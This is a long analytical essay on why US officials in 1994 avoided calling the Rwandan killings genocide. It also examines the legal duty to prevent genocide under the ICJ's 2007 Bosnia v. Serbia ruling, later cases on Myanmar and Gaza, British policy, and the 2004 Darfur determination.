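The earlier decision had its origins in Somalia, where President George H. W. Bush had sent troops at the end of 1992 on what looked like a low-risk humanitarian mission. On 3 October 1993 American special forces tried to seize aides of Mohammed Farah Aideed, a warlord whose faction had killed two dozen Pakistani peacekeepers. Aideed's militia killed eighteen of the Americans and wounded seventy-three, and Somali television showed a crowd dragging a soldier's body through the streets of Mogadishu. A few days later Clinton announced that all US forces would leave within six months.

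The American troops had got into trouble while helping other countries' peacekeepers, so Pentagon officials came to regard any UN mission in a dangerous place as a risk to Americans, even if no Americans took part. If the peacekeepers ran into difficulty, the world would expect the United States to rescue them.

Two days after the battle in Mogadishu, the United States reluctantly voted to create UNAMIR. France had lobbied heavily for the mission, and Habyarimana had visited Washington and promised to carry out the Arusha Accords. Congress already owed the United Nations half a billion dollars. Prudence Bushnell, then the State Department's second-ranking official for Africa, said in 2014 that even her own bureau had not wanted the mission and had looked for every excuse to limit it.

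Colin Keating, New Zealand's ambassador, described how American negotiators did this. Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, peacekeepers supervise a settlement that both sides have accepted, while under Chapter VII the Security Council can authorise force. When Keating asked whether the troops could use force to keep Kigali secure, the Americans offered clearer wording, then withdrew it the next morning. He later learned that the Pentagon had objected that the clearer wording would turn the mission into a Chapter VII operation. The United States also secured a short mandate that would expire unless the Council renewed it. David Hannay, the British ambassador, said that the purpose was to press Habyarimana to keep his promises. The short mandate also meant that the United States could end the mission in April 1994 by letting it expire.

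### The push to withdraw UNAMIR

According to Human Rights Watch, American officials decided on the evening of 7 April that the mission could not move to Chapter VII, and began to suggest that it should leave. Fisher's *Declassified Documents Shed Light on the Effect of UN Decision to Withdraw*, which draws on 85 papers from the Clinton Library, concludes that the United States chose withdrawal even before ten Belgian peacekeepers were killed that day. The National Security Archive's *22 Years Later, US Still Classifying “Bombshell” Plan to Pull Peacekeepers Out* (2016) also refers to a secret American plan to remove the peacekeepers before the genocide. Scheffer, who was inside the government, recalled that officials were leaning towards withdrawal around 12 April but had not decided.

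These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The United States and Britain had considered a complete withdrawal in February, before the killing began, when the peace process stalled. The formal instruction came on 15 April.

By then Belgium was leaving. Its foreign minister, Willy Claes, did not want his country to be seen leaving alone, so he asked the State Department to support a withdrawal of the whole force, and Christopher agreed. A letter from Boutros-Ghali on 13 April also helped those who wanted to close the mission. Officials in Washington read it as a proposal to withdraw. A UN official later denied this, but Scheffer said the denial came too late.

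In the cable of 15 April, Christopher told Albright to demand "full, orderly withdrawal of all UNAMIR personnel". He wrote that he had fully considered the humanitarian arguments and found "insufficient justification" for keeping any of the force. According to Power, the cable owed much to Richard Clarke, who ran peacekeeping policy at the National Security Council. It bypassed Donald Steinberg, who handled Africa there, and Lake, the national security adviser, never saw it. When Bushnell told the State Department's Rwanda desk officer of the decision, he turned pale and said, "We can't." He had been keeping track of the civilians sheltering with the peacekeepers.

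Albright's deputy read the instruction to the Security Council. Gambari had already proposed a larger force with a stronger mandate on behalf of the non-aligned members, and he led the argument against leaving. Albright later wrote that listening convinced her that her government was on the wrong side. She left the room and telephoned the National Security Council. Hannay, who had told her she could not do it, recalled that she got her instructions changed. The Americans dropped their demand for a complete withdrawal within hours. They then pressed for a very small force, and on 21 April the Council voted to cut UNAMIR to 270.

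Who chose that number is still disputed. Hannay said the Council only recognised what had already happened, because the Belgian and Bangladeshi governments were taking their soldiers home. But UNAMIR had 2,539 personnel in late March, including 440 Belgians and 942 Bangladeshis, so it would still have had about 1,150 without them. More than 800 of these were Ghanaians, and Henry Anyidoho, their general and Dallaire's deputy, said they had given no sign of wanting to leave. Kovanda traced the figure to a low option from the UN secretariat, and Dallaire said the secretary-general had imposed it. Keating, who negotiated the resolution, said it was the only figure the American team would accept. Probably the secretariat supplied the low option and the United States refused to go above it.

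Dallaire kept about 500 soldiers anyway, in breach of the resolution. Power estimates that about 25,000 Rwandans had gathered at places his force was guarding. After the vote, Clarke wrote to Lake that the American delegation had added language about these people's safety to stop the rest of the Council from abandoning them. Power writes that "the opposite was true", and Gambari's and Keating's accounts support her.

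Clarke thought that without the Belgians the mission could not help anyone, and that its soldiers might die for nothing. He also thought that peacekeeping had almost no support left in Washington and that another failure would end it. Michael Barnett, a political scientist who was working at the US mission to the United Nations, shared that view at the time. Introducing Power's talk at the Carnegie Council, he recalled that he had probably been writing talking points for closing the operation. He later concluded that decent, well-meaning people at the United Nations had believed that staying out was morally right as well as practical. On this account, they believed that their duty was to the peacekeepers and to future missions.

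### Presidential Decision Directive 25

Clarke was also responsible for Presidential Decision Directive 25, the peacekeeping policy the administration released on 3 May. It listed sixteen factors for officials to consider. Seven applied whenever the United States voted on a mission that used other countries' soldiers, six more applied if Americans were to take part, and another three applied if Americans were likely to fight. The factors included whether American interests were at stake, whether there was a working ceasefire, whether Congress and the public would support the mission, and how it would end.

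Many accounts describe the directive as a product of Somalia. Scheffer, who helped to draft it, said work started in February 1993, eight months before the battle in Mogadishu, and that the battle only delayed its release. He described a bargain in which the Pentagon got its checklist and agreed to pay for the more dangerous missions, because the State Department could no longer afford peacekeeping. John Shattuck, a former head of human rights at the State Department, gave more weight to Somalia and to pressure from Congress. He called the directive a straitjacket and said officials were already following it in April.

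Scheffer recalled that within weeks of the start of the killing in Rwanda, the drafters responded with one change to the text, a clause requiring officials to weigh the consequences of doing nothing. Officials later used that clause to argue for intervention in Haiti and Kosovo, but it made little difference in Rwanda.

In early May Dallaire asked for about 5,000 well-armed soldiers to secure Kigali and then move outwards to people hiding in churches and schools. Clarke and the Pentagon's Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred protected zones on the borders, which would have kept American pilots out of the country. Clarke called the border plan the most practical one. Hannay said that most people at the United Nations treated it as a joke, because the killing was happening inside Rwanda and those who had escaped did not need protecting. Power adds that anyone trying to reach the zones would have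 had to get past the killers' roadblocks. The United States accepted a version of Dallaire's plan on 17 May. Two days later the United Nations asked for fifty American armoured vehicles, and officials spent a month arguing over who would pay for them and whether they should have wheels or tracks.

The Pentagon also turned down smaller measures. It rejected a proposal to jam the extremists' radio station from an aircraft, in part because the aircraft cost about $8,500 an hour to fly. State Department lawyers also objected, citing broadcasting agreements and free speech. None of these measures would have put American soldiers into battle, which supports Power's claim that staying out of Rwanda was itself a goal of US policy.

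A decision to stay out of Rwanda could have shaped the language officials used. Those who saw a civil war could call for a ceasefire, and those who saw a failed peacekeeping mission could call for its withdrawal. The word "genocide" suggested neither remedy. The dates are also consistent with this explanation, since Christopher sent the withdrawal cable about two weeks before the State Department's lawyers were discussing the word.

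The earlier decision does not explain why officials cared about the word. A government can say that a genocide is taking place and that it will not send troops. If officials thought they could not say both, they must have expected the first statement to make the second harder to defend, which is the fear Power describes. The United States also kept avoiding the word "genocide" after its policy changed. By 17 May it had gone from demanding that every peacekeeper leave to voting for 5,500 of them.

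### Ordinary caution

One explanation is legal caution, based on what diplomats knew and how they worked. Hannay said that everyone's instructions tended to come from foreign ministry lawyers, who would not allow the word "genocide" without a great deal of evidence, an approach he did not think sensible. He also said that the lawyers did not want to trigger the Genocide Convention, so his account supports both legal caution and fear of the consequences as explanations.

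Kovanda gave a more sympathetic account. He had known almost nothing about events in Rwanda for the first week, and genocide was so far outside a diplomat's normal experience that few people thought of it. An Argentine colleague spoke in good faith of a humanitarian catastrophe. Kovanda said that he and his colleagues had been slow to use the word but not reluctant. That is hard to reconcile with his remark at the same meeting about the duty to act.

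Some American specialists had a further reason to underestimate the killing. About 40,000 people had died in ethnic violence in neighbouring Burundi in October 1993, and the United States had done little. These specialists at first expected the massacres in Rwanda to be another outbreak of that kind. Bushnell remembered someone telling her that "these people do this from time to time". On 8 April she briefed reporters about the violence. The department's spokesman, Michael McCurry, spoke next and criticised foreign governments for not letting cinemas show *Schindler's List*. Nobody in the room connected the violence in Rwanda with his statement that the film proved one person could make a difference "in the midst of genocide".

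Alan Kuperman and Power disagree about how long officials could have been honestly uncertain. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2000, Kuperman argued that Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about two weeks after it began. Power replies that the definition depends on the killers' intent, for which there was evidence within days. Some of that evidence came from Joyce Leader at the embassy, but after she returned to Washington, the State Department put her in a back office to write daily summaries and told her not to contact her sources in Kigali. Even if Kuperman is right, Clinton could have known by around 20 April, seven weeks before Christopher's concession.

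Not every government waited for its lawyers before using the word. The French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, decided to use it in mid-May. Jean-Marc de La Sablière, who ran African affairs at the ministry and was with him at the time, recalled that it was not a legal decision and that Juppé had simply asked why they did not say it. Scheffer came to think that legal study was part of the problem, because it gave governments a reason to delay. He later proposed the term "atrocity crimes" so that officials could act on mass killing before anyone had settled which crime it was.

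The Bosnia explanation is that the State Department already had a settled phrase for the killing there, "acts of genocide." If its spokespeople had called the killing in Rwanda "genocide," reporters would have asked why the Bosnian Muslims deserved the weaker term. That question would have been awkward in April, when Serb forces were attacking the Bosnian town of Gorazde. Christopher's advisers cited consistency with Bosnia to support their recommendation in May, so this explanation is not just a later excuse.

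Consistency with policy on Bosnia explains much less than it seems to. The State Department had been using "acts of genocide" for Bosnia since the previous November, so officials could have used the same phrase for Rwanda in April without being inconsistent, but in public they used neither that phrase nor "genocide". This explanation also leaves open why Christopher had refused, a year earlier, to call the killing in Bosnia genocide. The memo of 28 April suggests that political expectations were part of the reason.

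Mediation is the most substantial of the ordinary reasons. Dallaire kept pressing for a ceasefire because the two sides were deadlocked. The RPF refused to stop fighting until the government stopped the massacres, and the government said it could not stop them while it was fighting the RPF. A mediator who accused one side of genocide might have lost its cooperation. American diplomats tried to look even-handed. Charles Murigande, the RPF's representative in Washington, said that for two or three weeks nobody at the State Department would see him, and that his first meeting took place outside the building. On 20 April the department sent a cable titled "Department Tells RPF to Stop the Fighting Now".

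But a ceasefire would have stopped the war without stopping the massacres, as Gambari told the Security Council in late April. Hannay came to think that it would only have legitimised a situation in which one side was murdering civilians behind its own lines. American officials were also not consistently neutral. The White House had named four Rwandan commanders on 22 April, and Bushnell was telephoning the army's chief of staff in the middle of the night to say that Clinton would hold him accountable for the killings. Neutrality did not keep them from accusing individuals, so it cannot fully explain why they avoided the word "genocide".

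### What officials said later

On 25 March 1998 Clinton told a crowd at Kigali airport that people like him, sitting in offices all over the world, "did not fully appreciate" the depth and speed of the killing. Power accepts that this was true in a narrow sense, since senior officials had described the dead as casualties of war. She argues that they could do so only by ignoring their own intelligence and the newspapers. On 10 April 1994 the *New York Times* had reported on its front page a Red Cross claim that tens of thousands were dead. Lynch adds that Leader sent Washington a cable about Hutu extremists in August 1992, and that US officials in Rwanda knew more than a year before the killing that such people were contemplating exterminating the Tutsi.

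Responding to Clinton, Dallaire said that the president "did not want to know", according to a *Foreign Policy* article reprinted by People's Pundit Daily. Some of Clinton's conduct supports this. He never called his senior advisers together to discuss Rwanda, though he asked repeatedly about one Rwandan, the human rights campaigner Monique Mujawamariya, whom he had met at the White House in December 1993. Bushnell said that the White House put more pressure on her over the search for Mujawamariya than over anything else during the crisis. Mujawamariya survived by hiding in her rafters, reached the United States and wrote to Clinton on 21 April about what was happening. According to Power, he seems to have lost interest in Rwanda once she was safe.

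Lake told Power that he could not fully explain his conduct. He said that he had perhaps blocked out what he knew, but more likely had been busy with Bosnia and Haiti or had believed that the government was doing all it could. Clarke said that he would "absolutely" do the same again. He defended the policy by arguing about what a UN force could have achieved, and did not claim to have doubted that the killing was genocide. Rice contrasted the logic of each decision with the moral consequences of all of them together. In 2014 Bushnell said that the plane crash and the Belgian withdrawal "gave us the excuse we needed to pull the plug".

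All these people gave their accounts knowing the outcome and how others judged them, so the accounts are somewhat less reliable. Bushnell's is more credible than most because it reflects badly on her own bureau. The accounts suggest that officials at different levels had different reasons for avoiding the word. A president who was not asking about the massacres had little need to fear a word for them, unlike his staff, who were drafting guidance on it.

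### Would they have used the word if nothing had followed?

The three explanations differ on whether the same officials would have used the word in April if they had expected nothing to follow from it. If they were afraid of the consequences, they would have used it. If they were exercising ordinary caution, they would still have waited for the lawyers, matched their language to Bosnia and tried to look neutral. If they avoided the word because of an earlier decision to stay out, the answer depends on what they believed. Officials who had come to see the killing as a war would have kept calling it one, while those who knew better but had a policy to defend would have used the word.

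Senior officials were probably not deliberately avoiding the word in the first two weeks. They were paying little attention, the specialists expected something like Burundi, and even campaigners held back from using the word. Scheffer recalls that officials were already separating "acts of genocide" from "genocide" on 12 April, which suggests the avoidance was deliberate, but this is only one person's recollection.

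From the last week of April, it is more likely that officials avoided the word partly because it would raise public expectations. Intelligence analysts used it in secret reports, where it could not have that effect. This is only suggestive, because the analysts did not make policy and had less to lose. A State Department memo of 28 April is better evidence, because it came from staff who advised on the wording. They discussed the legal question and also warned about what the public would expect. They would have had no reason to add the warning if the definition had been their only concern.

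Christopher's decision of 21 May is the clearest case, although it came too late to show what he would have done in April. Working from the same evidence about Rwanda, he let diplomats in Geneva vote for a resolution that contained the word "genocide" but allowed spokespeople in Washington to say only "acts of genocide". Matching the language used for Bosnia could explain the difference, but that language had itself come out of concern about expectations.

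Power told Frontline that non-intervention was the American objective from the start, and she also wrote that officials avoided the word "genocide" because they feared having to act. The two explanations are compatible, because the decision to stay out explains the fear. A government trying to raise troops for a rescue would have found the word useful for persuading Congress and other countries, so it was a threat only to a government that had already chosen not to intervene.

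## Whether a finding of genocide obliges a state to act

On 26 May 1994, Alan Kreczko, the National Security Council's legal adviser, emailed Donald Steinberg of the Council's staff that a finding of genocide in Rwanda would not "create a legal obligation to take particular action". The State Department was then telling reporters that the question of genocide was "under very active consideration". Human rights groups, Kreczko noted, argued that a state which fails to act shares legal responsibility as an accomplice. "We would not agree," he wrote. He added that a determination would increase the political pressure to do something. The email, in the Clinton Library's Rwanda file, contains no legal reasoning and ends with an apology for missing a noon deadline.

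Christopher's advisers had told him much the same in their memo of 21 May. The International Court of Justice first ruled on these points in 2007, when it agreed with Kreczko that failing to act does not make a state an accomplice. But its reading of the Genocide Convention made the rest of his advice much less reassuring.

### The readings available in 1994

In Article I of the Genocide Convention, the parties "undertake to prevent and to punish" genocide. On a narrow reading, this is a statement of purpose, which the later articles require the parties to carry out by passing criminal laws, trying suspects and granting extradition. Only Article VIII deals with getting others to act against a genocide under way, and it provides that a party "may" ask the United Nations for help. If the drafters had meant each party to stop genocides in other countries, they would hardly have made even that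 request optional.

The broad reading starts from the word "undertake", which states ordinarily use to accept an obligation in a treaty. Prosecution comes after the crime, so a party that only prosecutes has not fulfilled its promise to prevent genocide. The drafting history also favours this reading. The drafters moved the promise from the preamble to Article I and removed words that would have tied it to the articles that followed.

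The accomplice argument relies on Article III, which makes complicity in genocide punishable. According to this argument, a government that knows about a genocide, could stop it and does nothing has helped the killers. This was the weakest of the three positions, because an accomplice normally has to give some help. Without that requirement, every well-informed government would be in nearly the same legal position as the one arming the militias.

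American lawyers had little case law to guide them. On 8 April 1993, a year before the killing in Rwanda began, the Court had ordered Yugoslavia to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide in Bosnia, citing its undertaking in Article I. But this was an emergency order to a neighbouring state with close ties to the forces accused of the killing. It did not settle what a distant country was obliged to do, so Kreczko's advice was defensible.

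### What the Court held in 2007

The order came in a case that Bosnia had brought against Yugoslavia and that Serbia later inherited, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, usually called Bosnia v. Serbia. The ICJ decided it on 26 February 2007. The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when they murdered some 8,000 Muslim men and boys. They did not find Serbia responsible for committing that genocide or for complicity in it, but they held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent it.

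The judges rejected the narrow reading of Article I. In paragraphs 162 to 165, they held that the undertaking is a separate obligation, additional to those in the later articles. In response to the argument from Article VIII, they held in paragraph 427 that a state that has referred a genocide to the United Nations must still do what it can itself, within the limits of the UN Charter and any decisions the UN has taken.

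Paragraph 430 defines the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state has to try but does not have to succeed. The state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide as far as possible. It breaches the duty if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power that might have contributed to prevention.

How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people who are committing genocide or are likely to. The judges named several things that affect this capacity:

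- how far the state is from the events
- how strong its political and other links are with the main actors
- what international law permits it to do in its position

A powerful neighbour that pays the killers' army therefore has a much greater duty to act than a small country on another continent. But a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed. The judges rightly noted that several states acting together might have achieved what one could not, and if each could plead that it was too weak alone, none would be responsible.

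Under paragraph 431, the duty to act arises when a state "learns of, or should normally have learned of," a serious risk that someone will commit genocide. The judges said it would be absurd for a duty of prevention to begin only once the killing had started. From the moment the duty arises, a state with means likely to deter the suspected organisers must use them as far as circumstances permit. Because the duty also covers risks a state should normally have learned of, a government cannot avoid it by not reading its own reports.

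Under the same paragraph, a state could be held responsible afterwards only if somebody committed genocide or one of the related crimes in Article III. A government that ignored a serious risk had not broken the treaty if no such crime followed.

Paragraph 432 answers the accomplice argument. Complicity requires actively helping the perpetrators, while a state can breach the duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing. An accomplice must also know that genocide is under way or about to begin, whereas a state can breach the duty to prevent if it is aware of a serious danger of genocide.

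In Serbia's case, Yugoslavia's leaders had political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs that no other party to the Convention had, and the Court's 1993 orders had already put them on notice. The complicity claim failed because the judges were not satisfied that Belgrade knew for certain that a genocide was imminent. But its leaders could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy Srebrenica. Belgrade said it had been powerless, but the judges answered in paragraph 438 that this was inconsistent with its known influence and that it had not shown that it took any initiative. They awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not proved that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent it.

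Leonid Skotnikov, one of the three judges who voted against this finding, objected that the majority had replaced control over territory or people, which a court can measure, with a subjective idea of influence. He had a point that the new test is vague. Serbia had exceptional influence and made no effort to prevent the genocide, so the judgment gives little guidance on how much a state with moderate influence has to do.

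### What follows for the United States in 1994

On the Court's reading, a government's duty to prevent genocide depends on what it knows, or ought to know, about the risk. It therefore has the same duty whether or not it uses the word "genocide".

Kreczko's sentence is still literally correct. A determination creates no obligation, because the obligation begins well before a government is sure that genocide is taking place. The treaty also doesn't require any "particular action", since a state may choose among the means it has. But Steinberg could easily have concluded from the email that the government was legally free to do nothing, when on the Court's reading it had a duty to act.

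Human rights groups correctly argued that inaction could violate the Genocide Convention, but they were wrong about complicity. Their case would have been stronger if they had relied on Article I alone.

The 2007 judgment decided what the treaty's text already meant, so it also applies to what the treaty required in 1994. The judges applied their reading to Serbia's conduct in July 1995, barely a year after the killing in Rwanda, and the same article had bound the United States since 1989. It is a fair defence of the lawyers in Washington that they could not have read the judgment in 1994, but this does not change the obligation.

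The knowledge test would have been easy to meet. In January 1994 UN headquarters told Dallaire to share his informant's warning about the registration of Tutsi with the American, Belgian and French ambassadors in Kigali. A warning from one uncorroborated informant may not establish a serious risk. But by the last week of April CIA analysts were writing of "the genocide", so a court could hardly have found that the government was unaware of the danger. Their secret reports, which did not oblige anyone to speak in public, would have been the best evidence against the United States.

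The United States' capacity to act is harder to judge. It was far away, had never been the main supporter of Habyarimana's army, and had closed its embassy by 10 April. France had much stronger links with the men in charge. But the United States had a permanent seat on the Security Council, officials who could reach Rwandan commanders by telephone, an aircraft that could have jammed the radio station, and armoured vehicles that the United Nations wanted. Richard Clarke defended the policy by arguing that a UN force could not have achieved much. That defence would not have been enough, because he would have had to show that none of these measures could have contributed anything.

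The law did not require the United States to invade Rwanda, though many officials seem to have feared that it did. A state may act only within the limits of international law. In an emergency order in Ukraine's case against Russia in March 2022, the Court doubted that the Convention authorises one country to use force in another to stop an alleged genocide. The United States would have needed the Security Council's approval or Rwanda's consent to send troops.

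The government also publicly named four commanders, and Prudence Bushnell gave warnings by telephone, which was more than Serbia had shown it did. But in April the United States had pushed to withdraw the peacekeepers. This is the strongest ground for saying that it breached Article I, because it could have left the force in place without sending American soldiers. A breach is therefore arguable, but less clear than Serbia's.

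### The US reservation and the lack of a court

Other states could not have tested that argument in court on their own. Article IX of the Convention lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice, but the US reservation required American consent for any case involving the United States.

State Department lawyer Donoghue (1994) explained in *Mechanisms for Holding Individuals Accountable for Events in Rwanda*, a memo of 21 June for the department's Africa bureau, that such reservations apply reciprocally. If the United States sued Rwanda for genocide, Rwanda could invoke the American reservation, and the Court would probably find that it had no jurisdiction. Donoghue thought that other states might be able to sue, unless Rwanda had a relevant reservation of its own. Rwanda did have one, which it kept until 2008.

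The Court later confirmed that such reservations work. In 1999 Yugoslavia accused the United States of genocide over NATO's bombing campaign. The United States refused to consent to the case, and the Court dismissed it for a manifest lack of jurisdiction. In 2006 the Court upheld Rwanda's reservation in a case brought by the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

American courts offer no way to enforce the duty to prevent genocide. Donoghue described the US statute as implementing Articles II to VI of the Convention, a range that excludes the duty to prevent in Article I. Congress also specified that the statute creates no right enforceable in court. In November 2023 Palestinian organisations and individuals sued President Biden and two members of his cabinet in California for failing to prevent genocide in Gaza and for complicity in it. The judge, Jeffrey White, found it plausible that Israel's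 conduct amounted to genocide but dismissed the case in January 2024 because the US constitution leaves foreign policy to the elected branches. An appeals court upheld the dismissal that July.

The objection that no court could have enforced the duty on the United States is correct, but it does not follow that there was no duty. In the Rwandan case of 2006, the judges held that a reservation to Article IX affects only the Court's jurisdiction, not the substantive obligations. In paragraph 148 of the 2007 judgment, they held more generally that obligations remain legally binding even where no court can hear a dispute about them.

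The objection is more useful as evidence about motives. The State Department lawyers whose worries appear in the Pentagon paper of 1 May cannot have feared losing a case in The Hague, since no case could have gone ahead without American consent. The remaining risk was that other governments, Congress and campaigners would accuse the United States of breaking a treaty that it had taken forty years to ratify. The penalty would have been purely political, so the fear of a legal duty was very close to the political pressure Kreczko described.

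### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled for the first time that a state had itself committed genocide. The Gambia, a West African country with no direct part in the events, had sued Myanmar in 2019 over its army's August 2017 campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. According to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), the judges split nine to six. They found that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya, and ordered Myanmar to let refugees return, prosecute those responsible and pay compensation. The Court cannot enforce these orders itself, so if Myanmar ignores them, the matter goes to the Security Council.

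Keitner (2026), in *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, reports that the majority also found Myanmar responsible for failing to prevent genocide. The law on this duty appears to have changed. Milanovic (2026), in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!), identifies one clear departure from the Court's earlier case law, which concerns the duty to prevent. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, says the Court now recognizes that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide.

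In 2007 the judges held that a state breached its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide followed. If Pavlopoulos is right, a government can now break the treaty by ignoring a serious risk of genocide, even if none follows. Whether the event is called genocide would then matter even less than before, because a state could be in breach over an event that was not genocide.

Proving genocide itself remains difficult. In the second part of his analysis for EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic writes that the Court still demands "fully conclusive" evidence, which he considers practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. When evidence of intent is circumstantial, intent to destroy the group must be the only reasonable inference. Milanovic thinks the majority applied these tests more flexibly than in the past, and he sees some merit in the dissenting judges' complaint that the majority weakened the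 rules in practice while keeping them in name.

A state may thus have to act on evidence too weak to prove genocide in court. A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar had used a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", and the judges treated its findings with some caution for that reason. A foreign ministry deciding whether there is a serious risk does not need the same caution. It is supposed to act before conclusive evidence exists, because much of that evidence appears only after people have been killed.

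Myanmar argued that it had been fighting insurgents. Milanovic reports that, in the Court's view, the intent to destroy a group can exist alongside other, compatible aims, so an army may commit genocide while also trying to win a war. Many American officials were confused on this point in 1994 and treated what was happening in Rwanda as either war or genocide.

### Gaza and the states that supply arms

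South Africa sued Israel under the Convention in December 2023 over its offensive in Gaza. Israel denies the accusation, and a final judgment is years away. Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, thinks that the Myanmar ruling considerably strengthens the legal case against Israel, but that politics may make the Court more cautious.

Whether other governments must act depends mainly on whether they already know of a serious risk of genocide. On 26 January 2024 the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent acts of genocide against Palestinians in Gaza. It found that at least some of the rights South Africa asserted were plausible and that they faced a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. That April, more than 600 British lawyers, including the former Supreme Court president Lady Hale, argued that the order had put Britain on notice of a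 plausible risk of genocide and that Britain had to stop supplying arms to Israel.

Joan Donoghue, the president of the Court who read out the order, had drafted the State Department's legal analysis of Rwanda thirty years before. After leaving the Court, she told the BBC that the judges had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, not that the claim of genocide was plausible. Her correction weakens the argument that the order alone proved a serious risk, but the order was never the only evidence, and a state has to consider everything it knows, including its own intelligence.

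In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany, claiming that German arms exports to Israel breached several obligations, including the duty to prevent genocide. On 30 April the judges refused by fifteen votes to one to order an immediate halt to the exports. Germany had shown that the value of its approved exports had fallen steeply since the previous autumn and that it reviewed each licence. But the judges declined to dismiss the case and reminded all states of their obligations concerning arms sent to parties to a conflict. Arms exports are a natural test of the 2007 rule because a supplier has some influence over the buyer and can use it just by withholding a licence.

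### Britain's position that only courts determine genocide

British governments have long held that a competent court, not ministers, should determine whether genocide has occurred. This policy keeps the word out of diplomacy and lobbying and spares ministers the kind of argument that took up so much of Christopher's time, but waiting for a court can take many years. The armed group Islamic State attacked the Yazidis of northern Iraq in 2014, and Britain acknowledged that "acts of genocide" had taken place only in August 2023, after a German court had convicted one of the group's members. The judgment on Myanmar came nine years after the killings.

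A court can determine whether genocide has taken place. But the duty to prevent genocide depends on whether there is a serious risk of it, and a government that waits for a court to decide that will be too late to prevent it.

British ministers have in practice made their own assessments. In September 2024 the government suspended about 30 of some 350 licences for arms exports to Israel, citing a clear risk that Israel might use the items in serious violations of the laws of war. It exempted F-35 fighter parts that went into an international pool, saying that stopping them would disrupt the whole programme and harm international security. A year later the foreign secretary, David Lammy, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the government had considered the risk of genocide and had not concluded that Israel was acting with the necessary intent. A court must establish that intent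 to find genocide, but under the duty to prevent, a government needs to ask how likely it is that such an intent exists or will form.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the F-35 exemption in the High Court in London, relying partly on Article I of the Convention. The judges dismissed the claim on 30 June 2025. British courts do not generally enforce treaties that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, and Parliament has never done this for the duty to prevent genocide. The judges also said that whether to leave the F-35 programme was a political decision for ministers, who answer to Parliament and the voters. The government, however, had left it to the courts to determine whether genocide was occurring.

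## Whether using the word leads to action

In 1994 State Department staff warned that using the word "genocide" would make people expect the government to act. Human rights groups asked the government to use the word for the same reason. The main test of this belief came on 9 September 2004, when Secretary of State Colin Powell told a Senate committee that the attacks on civilians in Darfur, a region of western Sudan, were genocide. Powell chose the occasion and presented evidence, whereas Warren Christopher, the secretary of state in 1994, had used the word only after reporters pressed him.

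### The survey of refugees from Darfur

About six million people lived in Darfur, most of them Muslims. In February 2003 rebels from its non-Arab groups took up arms, complaining that the government neglected the region and shut them out of power. The government armed Arab militias, the Janjaweed, which attacked non-Arab villages alongside government soldiers. By August 2004 the attackers had completely destroyed more than 405 villages. About 200,000 people had fled to Chad, and another 1.2 million were displaced within Sudan. These figures come from the US State Department's *Documenting Atrocities in Darfur* (2004), a summary of the evidence that Powell used.

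President George W. Bush's administration was less afraid of the word than Clinton's. According to Buchwald and Keith, Bush had written "not on my watch" in the margin of a memo about the American response to Rwanda. In April 2004, around the tenth anniversary of the Rwandan killing, US diplomats at the UN Commission on Human Rights accused Sudan of ethnic cleansing, which means driving a group out of an area rather than destroying it. Theirs was the only delegation to object to a resolution they thought too mild. In July both houses of Congress called the attacks in Sudan genocide, and Powell signalled he would do the same if a proper investigation supported it.

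Investigators had little access to Darfur itself, so the State Department sent a team to the refugee camps in eastern Chad in July and August. The Coalition for International Justice, a non-profit group, recruited most of the team. Interviewers picked a sector of a camp at random, started from a fixed point and went to every tenth dwelling. There they listed the adults, chose one at random and interviewed that person in private through a translator. They spoke to 1,136 refugees, who reported the following:

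- About four fifths had seen the complete destruction of their village.
- 61 per cent had seen someone kill a member of their family.
- Two thirds said that aircraft had bombed their village.
- About half said that soldiers and militiamen had attacked together, a quarter blamed soldiers alone, and 14 per cent blamed militiamen alone.
- About a third had heard racial insults during the attack.
- Of 400 people whom the team asked about rebels, nearly nine in ten said there had been no rebel activity in or near their village beforehand.

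Sudan's government maintained that it had been unable to stop the militias, which is hard to believe because three quarters of the refugees had seen its soldiers take part. The answers about rebels also suggest that most of these villages were not military targets, though villagers might not have known about nearby rebels or might have preferred not to mention them.

The sample represented the camps better than Darfur as a whole. The Fur, the region's largest non-Arab group, made up only 8 per cent of those interviewed, while 46 per cent were Zaghawa and 30 per cent Massalit. Most of the 2.2 million people affected by the violence had never reached Chad. The political scientist Scott Straus, who admires the survey, adds in African Arguments' *Darfur* (2009) that it covers only 2003 and 2004, probably the worst period, and cannot show whether genocide continued afterwards.

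The survey's evidence was weakest on intent. Some refugees reported attackers shouting that they had orders "to kill all the blacks", which is direct evidence of a wish to destroy a group. But men who only wanted to drive farmers off their land might have used many of the same insults. The department's published summary described the attacks as crimes against humanity, which do not require proof of intent to destroy a group.

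State Department officials disagreed about how strong the case was. The legal adviser said the facts could justify either conclusion. Pierre-Richard Prosper, the ambassador for war crimes issues, thought the evidence of genocide was overwhelming, but recalled that the most compelling evidence of intent had not come from the survey. Donoghue had found the case for genocide in Rwanda much clearer, even without a survey.

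### What Powell said would follow

A scholar who later interviewed Powell concluded that he called the violence in Darfur genocide because he believed this would push the UN Security Council to respond. He did not want the word to commit the United States to anything more. "No new action is dictated by this determination," he told the senators (Powell 2004, *The Crisis in Darfur*). He said the government was already doing everything it could, and asked them not to be "too preoccupied with this designation".

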